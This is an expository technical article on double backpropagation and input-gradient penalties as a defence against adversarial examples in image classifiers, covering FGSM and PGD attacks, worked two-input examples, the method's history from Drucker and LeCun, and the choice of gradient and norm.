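# Double Backpropagation and Input-Gradient Penalties for Adversarial Robustness

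## The penalty and the attacks it is meant to resist

An input-gradient penalty is a term added to a neural network's training objective. The term is large when small changes to the input would change the network's error quickly, so training with it favours networks whose error changes little near each training example. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced the idea in 1991 under the name double backpropagation, hoping to improve accuracy on new data. Around 2017, researchers revived it as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed by a small amount so that the network misclassifies them. Many researchers call the technique input gradient regularization.

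### One loss, two gradients

The networks discussed here are classifiers, which take an input x (for an image, a list of d pixel values) and return a probability for each class. Petersen and Zech (2024) describe the standard construction in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to the sum. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. The weights and biases of the whole network are its parameters, θ. The last layer outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one.

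The loss L is a single number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is 0 when p = 1, about 0.69 when p = 0.5, and about 4.6 when p = 0.01. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the average loss over the training examples small.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For every parameter, the computer works out how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved a little, then shifts all the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes these derivatives efficiently. A forward pass computes and stores each layer's output, and a backward pass then applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the loss back to the first layer.

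The backward pass can continue to the input pixels, which gives the input gradient, g = ∇x L, a vector with one entry per input value. An entry of 2 means that raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. Training uses the parameter gradient, ∇θ L, to change the network and lower the loss with the input held fixed, while an attacker uses the input gradient to change the input and raise the loss with the network held fixed.

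### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely perceptible change to an image, found by maximising the network's error, could make a deep network misclassify it. The same change could fool a second network trained on different data. Earlier adversarial examples targeted linear spam filters, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces these to 2004 in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning.

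Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the usual definition of an adversarial example: for an input x with true label y, it is a point x + δ that the classifier does not label y, where the change δ has norm at most ε. The number ε is the attack size. Three norms matter here: the ℓ1 norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry. An ℓ∞ attack may therefore change every pixel, but none by more than ε. An ℓ1 attack limits the total change, which may all fall on one pixel. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the customary limit is an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, or 8 steps on the 256-step brightness scale of a digital image. As Zhao points out, none of these norms fully captures what people notice in a picture. They do make the attacker's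 power explicit, so that two laboratories can run the same test.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed. It takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Every pixel moves by exactly ε, up where its entry in g is positive and down where it is negative. Computing this step takes one backward pass. The attack can work with imperceptible steps because inputs have many dimensions. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a linear score with n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m. The sign step shifts that score by ε·m·n, which grows with n even though ε stays fixed. They also tested FGSM on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, a shallow softmax classifier got 99.9% of the images wrong. A step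 of 0.25 is easy to see, but people can still read the digits.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the stronger, slower relative of FGSM. It takes many small steps of size α, recomputes the input gradient after each, and whenever a step leaves the permitted region around the original image, moves the point back inside:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇x L(xₜ)) )

Here Π is the projection onto the set of inputs within ε of the original x. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around a single image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD.

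FGSM and PGD need the gradients of the model they attack. An attack computed on the model under test is a white-box attack, and NIST defines a white-box attacker as having full knowledge of the system. An attacker without that access can compute adversarial examples on another model and apply them to the target, which is a transferred attack. Transferred attacks often work, but usually less well, so a defence that resists them may still fail against white-box attacks.

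Adversarial training, the main alternative to the input-gradient penalty, generates adversarial examples as the network trains and teaches it to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on clean images with the loss on FGSM images. On MNIST this cut one network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues framed adversarial training as a min–max problem, in which the parameters minimise the loss at the worst point within ε of each training input. They used PGD to search for that point, which takes considerable computation because every PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass.

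Clean accuracy and robust accuracy summarise how well a defence works. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly after a stated attack of a stated size has altered them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at the customary ℓ∞ limit. The leading entry, which Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It still ranked first in the comparison in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

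Robust accuracy always depends on the attack used to measure it, and a better attack might succeed where that one failed, so reported values are best read as upper limits. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a set of several attacks, by default. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the test that researchers widely regard as the most reliable, but one RobustBench entry scores 18.50% under AutoAttack and only 7.40% under the strongest attack tried on that model.

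### The objective

The input-gradient penalty takes a different route from adversarial training. It leaves the training images alone and changes the quantity that training minimises. In the form that Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used when they tested it as a defence, the objective for each training example is

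L + λ‖g‖²

where ‖g‖² is the squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient, the sum of the squares of its entries, and λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The L term rewards a network for giving the correct class a high probability. The λ‖g‖² term rewards it for having a loss that barely moves when any pixel moves a little. With both together, the network has to be right on each training image and also insensitive to small disturbances of it.

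λ sets the trade-off between fitting the training data and keeping the input gradient small. If λ is zero, the objective is the ordinary loss. If λ is too large, training drifts towards a network that returns the same probabilities for every image, which has an input gradient of exactly zero but is useless as a classifier. The penalty also complicates training, because g is itself a derivative and gradient descent must differentiate it again with respect to the parameters.

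### How much damage a small attack can do

The link between this penalty and adversarial examples is a two-line calculation. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately a straight-line function of δ, and the attacker picks the δ that makes it largest:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of g·δ = ε‖g‖∗

The product g·δ is the sum of the products of matching entries of g and δ. The dual norm of g, written ‖g‖∗, is the largest value g·δ can take when δ has size 1. So to first order, an attack of size ε can raise the loss by at most ε times the dual norm of the input gradient.

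The attacker's best perturbation δ under each limit shows which norm is its dual. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each pixel can move by ε independently of the others, so the best perturbation, the FGSM step, moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry. Pixel i then adds ε|gᵢ| to the first-order rise in the loss, and the total rise is ε times the ℓ1 norm of g. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best δ points along g, and the rise is ε times the ℓ2 norm. Under an ℓ1 limit, the attacker changes only the pixel whose gradient entry is largest in absolute value, and the rise is ε times the ℓ∞ norm.

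*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) worked through these three cases and proposed minimising L + ε‖g‖∗. The penalty can be read as an estimate of how much the worst small attack would increase the loss. The same reasoning motivates the objective L + λ‖g‖², which squares the ℓ2 norm and replaces ε with a free weight λ.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) stress in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that random changes to many pixels partly cancel in the sum g·δ, while an attacker chooses every sign so that nothing cancels. The dual norm of g measures the resulting sum.

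### A worked example with two inputs

Logistic regression with two inputs and two labels, 1 and 0, is small enough to check by hand. In this example, the probability of label 1 is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where the score is z = w·x, the weights are w = (3, −4), and there is no bias. The input is x = (0.4, 0.3), and its true label is 1.

The score is 3 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.3 = 0, so p = 0.5 and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.693. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score is −(1 − p) = −0.5. The score changes with the input at the rate w and with the weights at the rate x, so the chain rule gives

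input gradient: g = −0.5 × (3, −4) = (−1.5, 2)

parameter gradient: −0.5 × (0.4, 0.3) = (−0.2, −0.15)

The input gradient g has an ℓ1 norm of 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, an ℓ2 norm of √(2.25 + 4) = 2.5 and an ℓ∞ norm of 2. The penalty ‖g‖² at this input is 6.25.

Now let an attacker make an ℓ∞ change of size 0.1. The signs of g are (−, +), so the worst change is (−0.1, +0.1), which moves the input to (0.3, 0.4). The estimate predicts a rise in the loss of 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. The true score at the new point is 0.9 − 1.6 = −0.7, the probability of the correct label drops to 0.33, and the loss is 1.103. It has risen by 0.41. The same check works for the other two norms:

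| Limit on the change, size 0.1 | Worst change | Dual norm of g | Predicted rise | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.1, +0.1) | ℓ1 = 3.5 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.06, +0.08) | ℓ2 = 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| ℓ1 | (0, +0.1) | ℓ∞ = 2 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Random changes have a much smaller effect. If each input moves up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, the average rise over the four possible outcomes is about 0.03.

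The prediction of 0.35 falls short of the true rise of 0.41 because the loss is curved. The estimate assumes the slope stays constant, but it steepens as the input moves. As the attack lowers p from 0.5 to 0.33, the factor 1 − p grows from 0.5 to 0.67, and the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient grows with it, from 3.5 to about 4.7. Only the estimated size of the rise is wrong, since Goodfellow and colleagues showed that for logistic regression the sign step is exactly the worst change within an ℓ∞ limit. The error also shrinks faster than the attack does. At ε = 0.05, half the original limit, the prediction is 0.175 and the true rise is 0.190, so the error falls to about a quarter, from 0.060 to 0.015.

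A deep network can bend far more sharply than this classifier, and nothing in g at a single point reveals how much. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, account for this by adding a correction to the estimate:

L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + ε‖g‖∗ + ω(ε)

The term ω(ε) is the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation, over all inputs and all changes up to size ε. The penalty acts directly on the middle term only, so when ω(ε) is large, the loss can still rise sharply under attack even if the input gradient is small.

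## Double backpropagation from 1991 to its revival

Drucker and LeCun developed double backpropagation while training networks to recognise characters. They presented the method at a conference in Seattle in July 1991 and at a workshop in Princeton that autumn, then published a journal article on it in November 1992.

### The 1991 proposal

Drucker and LeCun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, started from the idea that a small change to the input should hardly change the output. A slightly thicker pen stroke, for example, does not turn one letter into another. They added a term to the training loss, then called the "energy". The new term was computed from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input value.

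Ross and Doshi-Velez describe the 1992 version as a quadratic loss plus a penalty on how fast that loss changes with the input. With y for the outputs, t for the target values and J for the Jacobian, the loss and its input gradient are

L = ½‖y − t‖²

g = Jᵀ(y − t)

The input gradient is the sum of the outputs' derivatives, each weighted by that output's current error. An output that already equals its target contributes nothing, even if it varies steeply with the input.

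Drucker and LeCun differentiate ‖g‖² with respect to the weights by treating the backward pass as a second network. At each layer, the backward pass multiplies a vector by the layer's weights and by the slopes of its activation functions, much like a forward pass, so it can be attached to the end of the original network. The attached network takes the output error as its input, reuses the original weights in reverse order, and produces g. ‖g‖² is then a loss at the end of a network twice as deep, and ordinary backpropagation through the whole network gives its derivatives with respect to the weights. Each weight occurs in both halves, so its derivative is the sum of two contributions. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) describes this double-depth view and notes that Drucker and LeCun had already recognised it in 1992.

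*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori, 2017) reports that in 1991 Drucker and LeCun had to calculate the gradients by hand, and that this and slow hardware limited them to networks with two hidden layers.

In their 1992 journal article, *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and LeCun reported significant improvements with several architectures and test sets, especially for architectures that already performed very well with ordinary backpropagation. They also found that double backpropagation produced smaller weights, which kept the neurons' outputs in their linear region more of the time.

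An S-shaped activation function such as tanh is almost a straight line near zero (tanh 0.2 ≈ 0.197) and flattens out, or saturates, far from zero (tanh 3 ≈ 0.995). Small weights keep a neuron's summed input near zero, on the straight part. The penalty could instead have pushed neurons into saturation, since a saturated neuron has a tiny slope and so also passes on a small gradient.

Weight decay has a similar effect to double backpropagation, but it penalises the size of the weights rather than the derivatives. Flake and Pearlmutter (1999), in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*, explain that small weights and small derivatives are equivalent when a model's output is linear in its weights, but that in a nonlinear network the size of the weights does not always match the size of the derivatives.

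### Tangent Prop, flat minima and noise

LeCun also worked on a more selective relative of the method. Simard, Victorri and colleagues (1991), in *Tangent Prop*, used the fact that a digit stays the same digit when it shifts or turns a little. For each training image they computed a tangent vector, the direction in which the pixel values start to move under such a change. For a rotation, this means turning the image by a tiny angle, subtracting the original image and dividing by the angle. Training then minimises

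L + μ Σᵢ ‖J vᵢ‖²

where vᵢ is the tangent vector of the i-th transformation and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The product J vᵢ is the rate at which the outputs change as the image begins to shift or turn. Tangent vectors can be added together, so a network that is insensitive to small horizontal shifts and small vertical shifts is also insensitive to small diagonal ones.

Simard and colleagues argued that the obvious alternative, training on distorted copies of the images, is slow because the copies are so similar to the originals that each adds very little information. They compared the two approaches on a toy problem, a function of one variable with three plateaus. Training on nine points spread over the plateaus took 8,000 sweeps through the data to give a stable result. Tangent Prop, with one point per plateau and a derivative of zero imposed there, took 1,300. Each of its sweeps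 also took less computation, and the overall speedup was about tenfold. They also tried the method on 480 small images of handwritten digits, training on between 10 and 320 of them and testing on 160 others, and concluded that it reduces the training data a network needs.

Tangent Prop penalises the derivative only in directions that the designer lists, which suits a designer who knows which distortions to expect. Double backpropagation penalises it in every direction, including any that an attacker might choose.

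Flat minimum search, another idea from the period, is less similar to double backpropagation than it sounds. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994) searched for large regions of weight space where the error stays about equally small, reasoning that weights which need little precision describe a simpler network. In one experiment, networks classified points in a plane after training on 200 noisy examples, a task on which no method could get below 9.27% error. Ten ordinary networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, while ten trained with the new method ended at most 0.25 points above it.

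*L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) describes flat minima as a later use of double backpropagation, but Hochreiter and Schmidhuber sought minima where the loss changes little when the weights change and the input is held fixed. Sensitivity to the weights is separate from sensitivity to the input, as the two-input classifier in the previous section shows. Its input gradient was −0.5 times the weights and its parameter gradient was −0.5 times the input, so large weights and a small input would make the loss steep with respect to the input and flat with respect to the weights.

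Training with noise is much more closely related to double backpropagation. Many practitioners added fresh random noise to each input every time they presented it to the network. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, showed that for many kinds of noise this is approximately equivalent to adding a smoothing penalty. However, averaging out the noise requires many more presentations of the data.

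Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, gave the penalty in a usable form. Suppose the noise has mean zero and variance η² on every input value, and that the noise on different input values is uncorrelated. Expanding the network's outputs in powers of the noise and averaging gives the ordinary loss plus η² times an extra term. That extra term contains squared first derivatives of the outputs, but also second derivatives multiplied by the errors y − t, which are expensive to compute and can be negative without limit. Bishop showed that the second-derivative part vanishes, to order η², at the minimum of the total loss, because there the output for each input equals the average of its targets. For a quadratic loss, training with noise therefore leads to the same network as minimising

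L + η² · ½ Σₖ Σᵢ (∂yₖ/∂xᵢ)²

averaged over the data. The result holds only when η is small enough for the higher powers of the noise to be negligible. It also assumes plenty of data and a network flexible enough to reach the average targets.

Bishop's penalty uses the input derivatives of the outputs and Drucker and LeCun's uses those of the loss, but the two nearly coincide when the loss is cross-entropy. For a classifier with a single output probability y, Bishop's version divides each squared derivative by y(1 − y). The input gradient of the loss has length ‖∇y‖/y if the true label is 1 and ‖∇y‖/(1 − y) if it is 0. Averaging the squares of these lengths, weighting each label by the network's probability for it, gives ‖∇y‖²/(y(1 − y)). To this order, training with noise is therefore double backpropagation with λ = η²/2, provided the network's probabilities are accurate.

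The two-input classifier, whose penalty ‖g‖² was 6.25, can be used to check Bishop's formula. Moving each input up or down by 0.1 at random corresponds to η² = 0.01, so the formula predicts an average rise in the loss of 0.005 × 6.25 ≈ 0.031. Averaging the four possible outcomes gives 0.03.

Goodfellow and colleagues called noise with zero mean and zero covariance "very inefficient" at preventing adversarial examples, because random changes do much less damage than chosen ones. Noise can also impose only a weak penalty, because a λ of 1 would require a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is larger than a pixel's whole 0-to-1 range and far outside the range in which Bishop's approximation holds. An explicit penalty has no such limit on λ.

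### Retesting the generalization claim

A quarter of a century later, Varga and colleagues tested whether the penalty improves accuracy on unchanged images, which was Drucker and LeCun's original purpose. They used modern networks and, in most experiments, deliberately small training sets, where overfitting is worst. The network was a convolutional one with 61,706 parameters for MNIST and a residual one with about 2.5 million for CIFAR-10. They drew a new random training set for each of ten runs and averaged the results. They also tested their own variant of double backpropagation, which penalises the input gradient of a randomly weighted sum of the logits. The journal version (Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori, 2018) added CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

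| Training images | Ordinary training | Double backpropagation | Random-logit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2,000 | 97.39% (0.11) | 97.89% (0.12) | 97.79% (0.12) |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 | 55.63% (2.06) | 57.45% (1.79) | 59.24% (1.48) |
| CIFAR-100, 20,000 | 49.56% (2.96) | 48.72% (2.84) | 52.49% (0.65) |

*Clean test accuracy, with the standard deviation over ten runs in brackets.*

On MNIST, double backpropagation cut the error rate from 2.61% to 2.11%, a reduction of about a fifth and several times the spread between runs. It was also the most accurate method compared at every training-set size up to 20,000 images. It combined well with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, but did not improve a network that used batch normalization, which rescales the values inside each layer.

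The evidence from photographs is weaker. On CIFAR-10 the gain is about as large as the spread between runs. On CIFAR-100 double backpropagation did slightly worse than ordinary training, but the difference is well within the spread. With the full CIFAR-10 training set and the usual random flips and shifts, accuracy rose from 93.71% to 94.14% at the best of seven penalty weights. Six of the seven weights beat the baseline, but Varga and colleagues ran each setting only once.

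The penalty weight λ was hard to set. In the 2,000-image experiments, the best λ was 50 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10, and on the full CIFAR-10 set it was 0.01. In a separate sweep on MNIST, accuracy rose with λ up to about 20 and then collapsed. Varga and colleagues suggest that results are sensitive to λ because the penalty fades as the network fits its training images, so λ must be large enough to matter early on but not so large that it prevents learning.

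They also checked Drucker and LeCun's 1992 observation that a larger λ produces smaller weights. It held without weight decay. With weight decay, the weights grew as λ increased, until accuracy collapsed. The 1992 finding therefore seems to hold for networks with no other restraint on their weights.

### The return as a defence

After Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 how easily tiny changes fool deep networks, several groups tried penalising sensitivity to the input, unaware of Drucker and LeCun's work. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016) reports that Goodfellow and colleagues and also Gu and Rigazio suggested a gradient penalty in 2014, but had trouble computing its derivative with respect to the weights. Gu and Rigazio settled for an approximation that penalised each layer separately. Lyu and colleagues introduced their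 family of dual-norm penalties in 2015. In the 2016 paper, Ororbia, Kifer and Giles independently arrived at Drucker and LeCun's formula and named it DataGrad, though their experiments used a finite-difference approximation.

Other groups developed related penalties, many of them in 2017. Sokolić and colleagues penalised the Jacobian of the output probabilities. Czarnecki and colleagues trained networks to match known derivatives of a target function, which are available when one network is trained to imitate another. Gulrajani and colleagues used an input-gradient penalty to stabilise the training of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Varga and colleagues took their idea from Gulrajani's paper and found the older papers only afterwards. They remark that these papers seldom cite one another, which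 made the earlier versions hard to find.

By then, libraries such as TensorFlow could differentiate a gradient automatically, and Varga and colleagues wrote the whole double-backpropagation penalty as one short statement of code. Drucker and LeCun had worked out this differentiation by hand for two hidden layers, but it now took no special effort for networks hundreds of layers deep.

Ross and Doshi-Velez came to the penalty through work on explaining predictions. The input gradient shows which pixels a prediction depends on, and in earlier work with Hughes they had penalised it on features that experts had marked as irrelevant, so that the network would rely on the relevant ones. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) points out that marking every feature as irrelevant, and keeping only the log-probability of the correct class, turns this objective into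 double backpropagation. Ross and Doshi-Velez suspected that a network with smooth, readable input gradients would also be harder to attack. They replaced the quadratic loss of 1992 with cross-entropy and tested the penalty as a defence, which, as far as they knew, nobody had yet analysed.

### The objection about nearby points

The suggestion that double backpropagation might work as a defence had already appeared in print. Ross and Doshi-Velez trace it to the paper in which Papernot and colleagues introduced defensive distillation, a method that trains a network a second time, on the softened probabilities from the first training. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* quotes an objection from earlier work that limiting sensitivity to infinitesimal changes "only provides constraints very near training examples", and so does not solve the problem of adversarial perturbations.

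A single tanh neuron illustrates this. At a training input of 0.2, a gentle neuron, tanh(x), has a slope of 0.96, while a steep one, tanh(20x), is already saturated and has a slope of only 0.03. A penalty measured only at that point would favour the steep neuron. Yet if an attacker moves the input from 0.2 to 0, the steep neuron's output falls from 0.999 to 0, while the gentle one's falls only from 0.197 to 0. *Gradient Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2018) makes a similar claim about whole networks, that minimising the gradient at the training points bends the loss surface sharply near them, so the first-order approximation fails and the defence fails with it.

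Varga and colleagues tested the objection by fitting a network to 100 noisy samples of the curve sin(5x), using the random-logit penalty. The network had enough capacity to be flat at every sample and jump in between. They confirmed this by adding a duplicate of each sample 0.001 away with the same target value, which the network learned to fit. Under the penalty, the network instead became smoother everywhere, and at the best penalty weight its error against the true curve fell by a factor of ten. Double backpropagation gave very similar curves.

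This is good evidence that gradient descent does not automatically exploit the loophole, but the setting was easy. A hundred samples on an interval of length 2 lie about 0.02 apart, which leaves little room for hidden jumps, whereas training images lie far apart in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The experiment also measured average error, whereas an attacker looks for the worst point. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* accepts the objection to using a gradient penalty alone, but points to evidence that combining one with adversarial training, which also trains on points away from the original images, increases robustness.

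## Which gradient is penalised, and in which norm

The objective L + λ‖g‖² penalises the squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient of the loss on the true label. A designer could instead differentiate another function of the network's outputs, or penalise a different norm, such as the unsquared ℓ1 norm, which is the dual norm for an ℓ∞ attack.

### The function behind the gradient

Let zₖ be the logit of class k and qₖ its probability. A cross-entropy loss compares these probabilities with a target distribution that gives class k a share tₖ, and its input gradient is

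Σₖ (qₖ − tₖ) ∇x zₖ

The vector ∇x zₖ is the logit gradient of class k, the rate at which the class's score changes with each pixel. Its weight is the gap between that class's output and target, as with the quadratic loss of 1992. With the usual target, 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, the weights are the prediction errors and the weighted sum of the logit gradients is g.

Ross and Doshi-Velez also tried a uniform target, tₖ = 1/K for each of the K classes. They call this penalty "certainty sensitivity", because it measures how fast the prediction moves towards or away from complete uncertainty. Over a range of λ, the true-label penalty gave slightly better accuracy against FGSM than the certainty penalty. The true-label penalty was sometimes more sensitive to λ, while the certainty penalty sometimes destabilised training. Using softened probabilities from an ordinarily trained network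 as targets worked about as well as using the true labels, but no better.

Using the network's own probabilities as the target had no visible effect. This follows from the formula if the code holds the target fixed, because every multiplier qₖ − tₖ is then zero. The comparison as a whole is weak evidence because it rests on FGSM accuracy, and a one-step attack can easily make a network look more robust than it is. Ross and Doshi-Velez left penalties on the logits themselves for future work.

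Because the probabilities add up to one, the true-label gradient can also be written with c as the true class:

g = Σₖ qₖ (∇x zₖ − ∇x z_c)

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive this form, though their paper prints it with the sign reversed, which does not affect the norm. A class with negligible probability adds almost nothing to the sum, and the whole sum is close to zero if the true class has nearly all the probability. They argue that this is an advantage because only points near the decision boundary need a smaller gradient. They contrast it with Hein and Andriushchenko's cross-Lipschitz regularization, which adds up the squared differences between the logit gradients of all pairs of classes, weighting every pair equally. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the loss-gradient penalties gave a much better balance of accuracy and robustness than cross-Lipschitz regularization at high penalty strengths.

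Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, point out that g measures how far the true class's logit gradient lies from the probability-weighted average over all classes. Adding the same vector to every logit gradient therefore leaves the penalty unchanged, just as adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Weight decay, in contrast, penalises such a shared component.

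Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, drop the loss altogether and penalise each class output fᵢ separately:

L + λ Σᵢ ‖∇x fᵢ‖₁

They do so because the loss gradient shrinks with the prediction error, but this requires a separate input gradient for every class. To save time in their later experiments, they replaced the sum of norms with the norm of the summed gradient, ‖Σᵢ ∇x fᵢ‖₁, which is a much weaker constraint. If the outputs are probabilities, they always sum to 1, so this norm is zero. If they are logits, the network can bring the norm to zero by shifting all the logits equally at each input, without changing any prediction.

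### A small gradient beside a nearby boundary

The two-input classifier shows how misleading the loss gradient can be. The weights are again w = (3, −4), the input is x = (0.4, 0.2) and the true label is 1. The score is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so p = 0.599 and the classifier is correct. The input gradient is −(1 − p)w = (−1.20, 1.61), with an ℓ2 norm of 2.01. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 moves the input to (0.3, 0.3), which lowers the score to −0.3 and flips the prediction.

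Multiplying both weights by 25 leaves the decision boundary unchanged, because the score is positive for exactly the same inputs, so the same attack still flips the prediction. But the score at x is now 10, p is 0.99995, and the prediction error 1 − p has shrunk to 0.000045. The ℓ2 norm of g falls to 0.0057. The first-order estimate of the increase in loss under the attack is 0.0008, while the true increase is about 7.5.

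Other functions behave differently under the same rescaling:

| Function differentiated | ℓ2 norm, w = (3, −4) | ℓ2 norm, w = (75, −100) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the true label | 2.01 | 0.0057 |
| Probability p | 1.20 | 0.0057 |
| Cross-entropy to the uniform distribution | 0.49 | 62.5 |
| Score z | 5 | 125 |

The gradient of the probability fades just as the loss gradient does, so penalising each class output avoids the problem only if the outputs are logits. Certainty sensitivity has the opposite problem, since it is zero on the decision boundary, where p = 0.5, and large wherever the classifier is confident. The gradient of the score never fades, but here it grows 25-fold even though the classifier is as easy to fool as before.

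Whether training would reach the second set of weights depends on where it starts. If all the weights grow by a common factor s, the norm of g rises from 2.01 to a peak of 3.48 at s ≈ 3.2, then falls. When λ is above about 0.026, growing the weights from s = 1 raises the penalty more than it lowers the ordinary loss, so gradient descent shrinks them, as Drucker and LeCun observed in 1992. The peak occurs where the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.78. The penalty favours smaller weights on correctly classified training points below that probability and larger weights on points above it. The larger weights shrink the gradient without moving the decision boundary.

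Defensive distillation produces a classifier very like the rescaled one. It divides the logits by a temperature during training, 50 in the experiments of Ross and Doshi-Velez, and omits the division afterwards, which multiplies the logits by 50. On MNIST the gradients of the distilled networks became so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and FGSM left the images unchanged. The apparent robustness disappeared when the attack images came from another model.

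Undefended networks also have some points like this. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on 10,000 ImageNet images. The norm averaged 3,013 for an ordinarily trained 50-layer network. A ten-step PGD attack failed on only 0.25% of the images, where the norm averaged 0.030. AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradients, fooled the network on every image. In an adversarially trained network of the same design, the norm averaged 11.8 where PGD failed and 86.8 where it succeeded, and 35% of the images also withstood AutoAttack.

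### ℓ1 against ℓ2

For any gradient with d entries,

‖g‖₂ ≤ ‖g‖₁ ≤ √d ‖g‖₂

The gradient's ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms are equal when only one entry is nonzero, and the ℓ1 norm is √d times the ℓ2 norm when all d entries have the same magnitude. For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072 and √d ≈ 55, so two networks with the same ℓ2 gradient norm could in principle differ 55-fold in their first-order vulnerability to an ℓ∞ attack.

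Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with each penalty and found nearly identical trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability after rescaling the penalty weights to match. Across their networks, the average ℓ1 norm was almost exactly proportional to the average ℓ2 norm. They suggest that the gradient's entries behave like uncorrelated random values of equal spread. If the entries were normally distributed, the ratio of the ℓ1 to the ℓ2 norm would be about 0.8√d, or 44 on CIFAR-10. They tested only small convolutional networks, and when they enlarged the images, the ratio did not simply grow in proportion to √d.

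Finlay and Oberman nevertheless match the norm to the attack, using a squared ℓ1 penalty against ℓ∞ attacks and a squared ℓ2 penalty against ℓ2 attacks. Matching adds no computation and guards against the proportionality failing in some networks.

### Growth with image size

The choice of norm also affects how well a λ chosen for small images works on large ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that at initialization the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient grows as √d, where d is the input dimension.

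The argument starts with a single neuron connected to all d pixels. Standard initialization gives its weights a variance of 1/d, which keeps the size of its output steady as d grows. Each weight has a typical size of 1/√d, so the d absolute values add up to about √d. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted linear growth because, in their estimate ε·m·n, they held the average weight magnitude m fixed as the number of inputs n increased.

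For a deep network, the derivative of a logit with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the logit, and each path contributes the product of its weights. The proof assumes that the activations are ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero, and that they switch off half of the neurons at random. The usual initialization gives each weight into a neuron with n inputs a variance of 2/n, so each step along a path contributes a factor of 2/n × 1/2 = 1/n to the average squared derivative. The number of paths cancels all of these factors except the input layer's, so the average squared derivative is 1/d. The logit gradient thus has an ℓ2 norm of about 1 and an ℓ1 norm proportional to √d, whatever the depth or width of the network. The loss gradient is a weighted sum of logit gradients and grows at the same rate.

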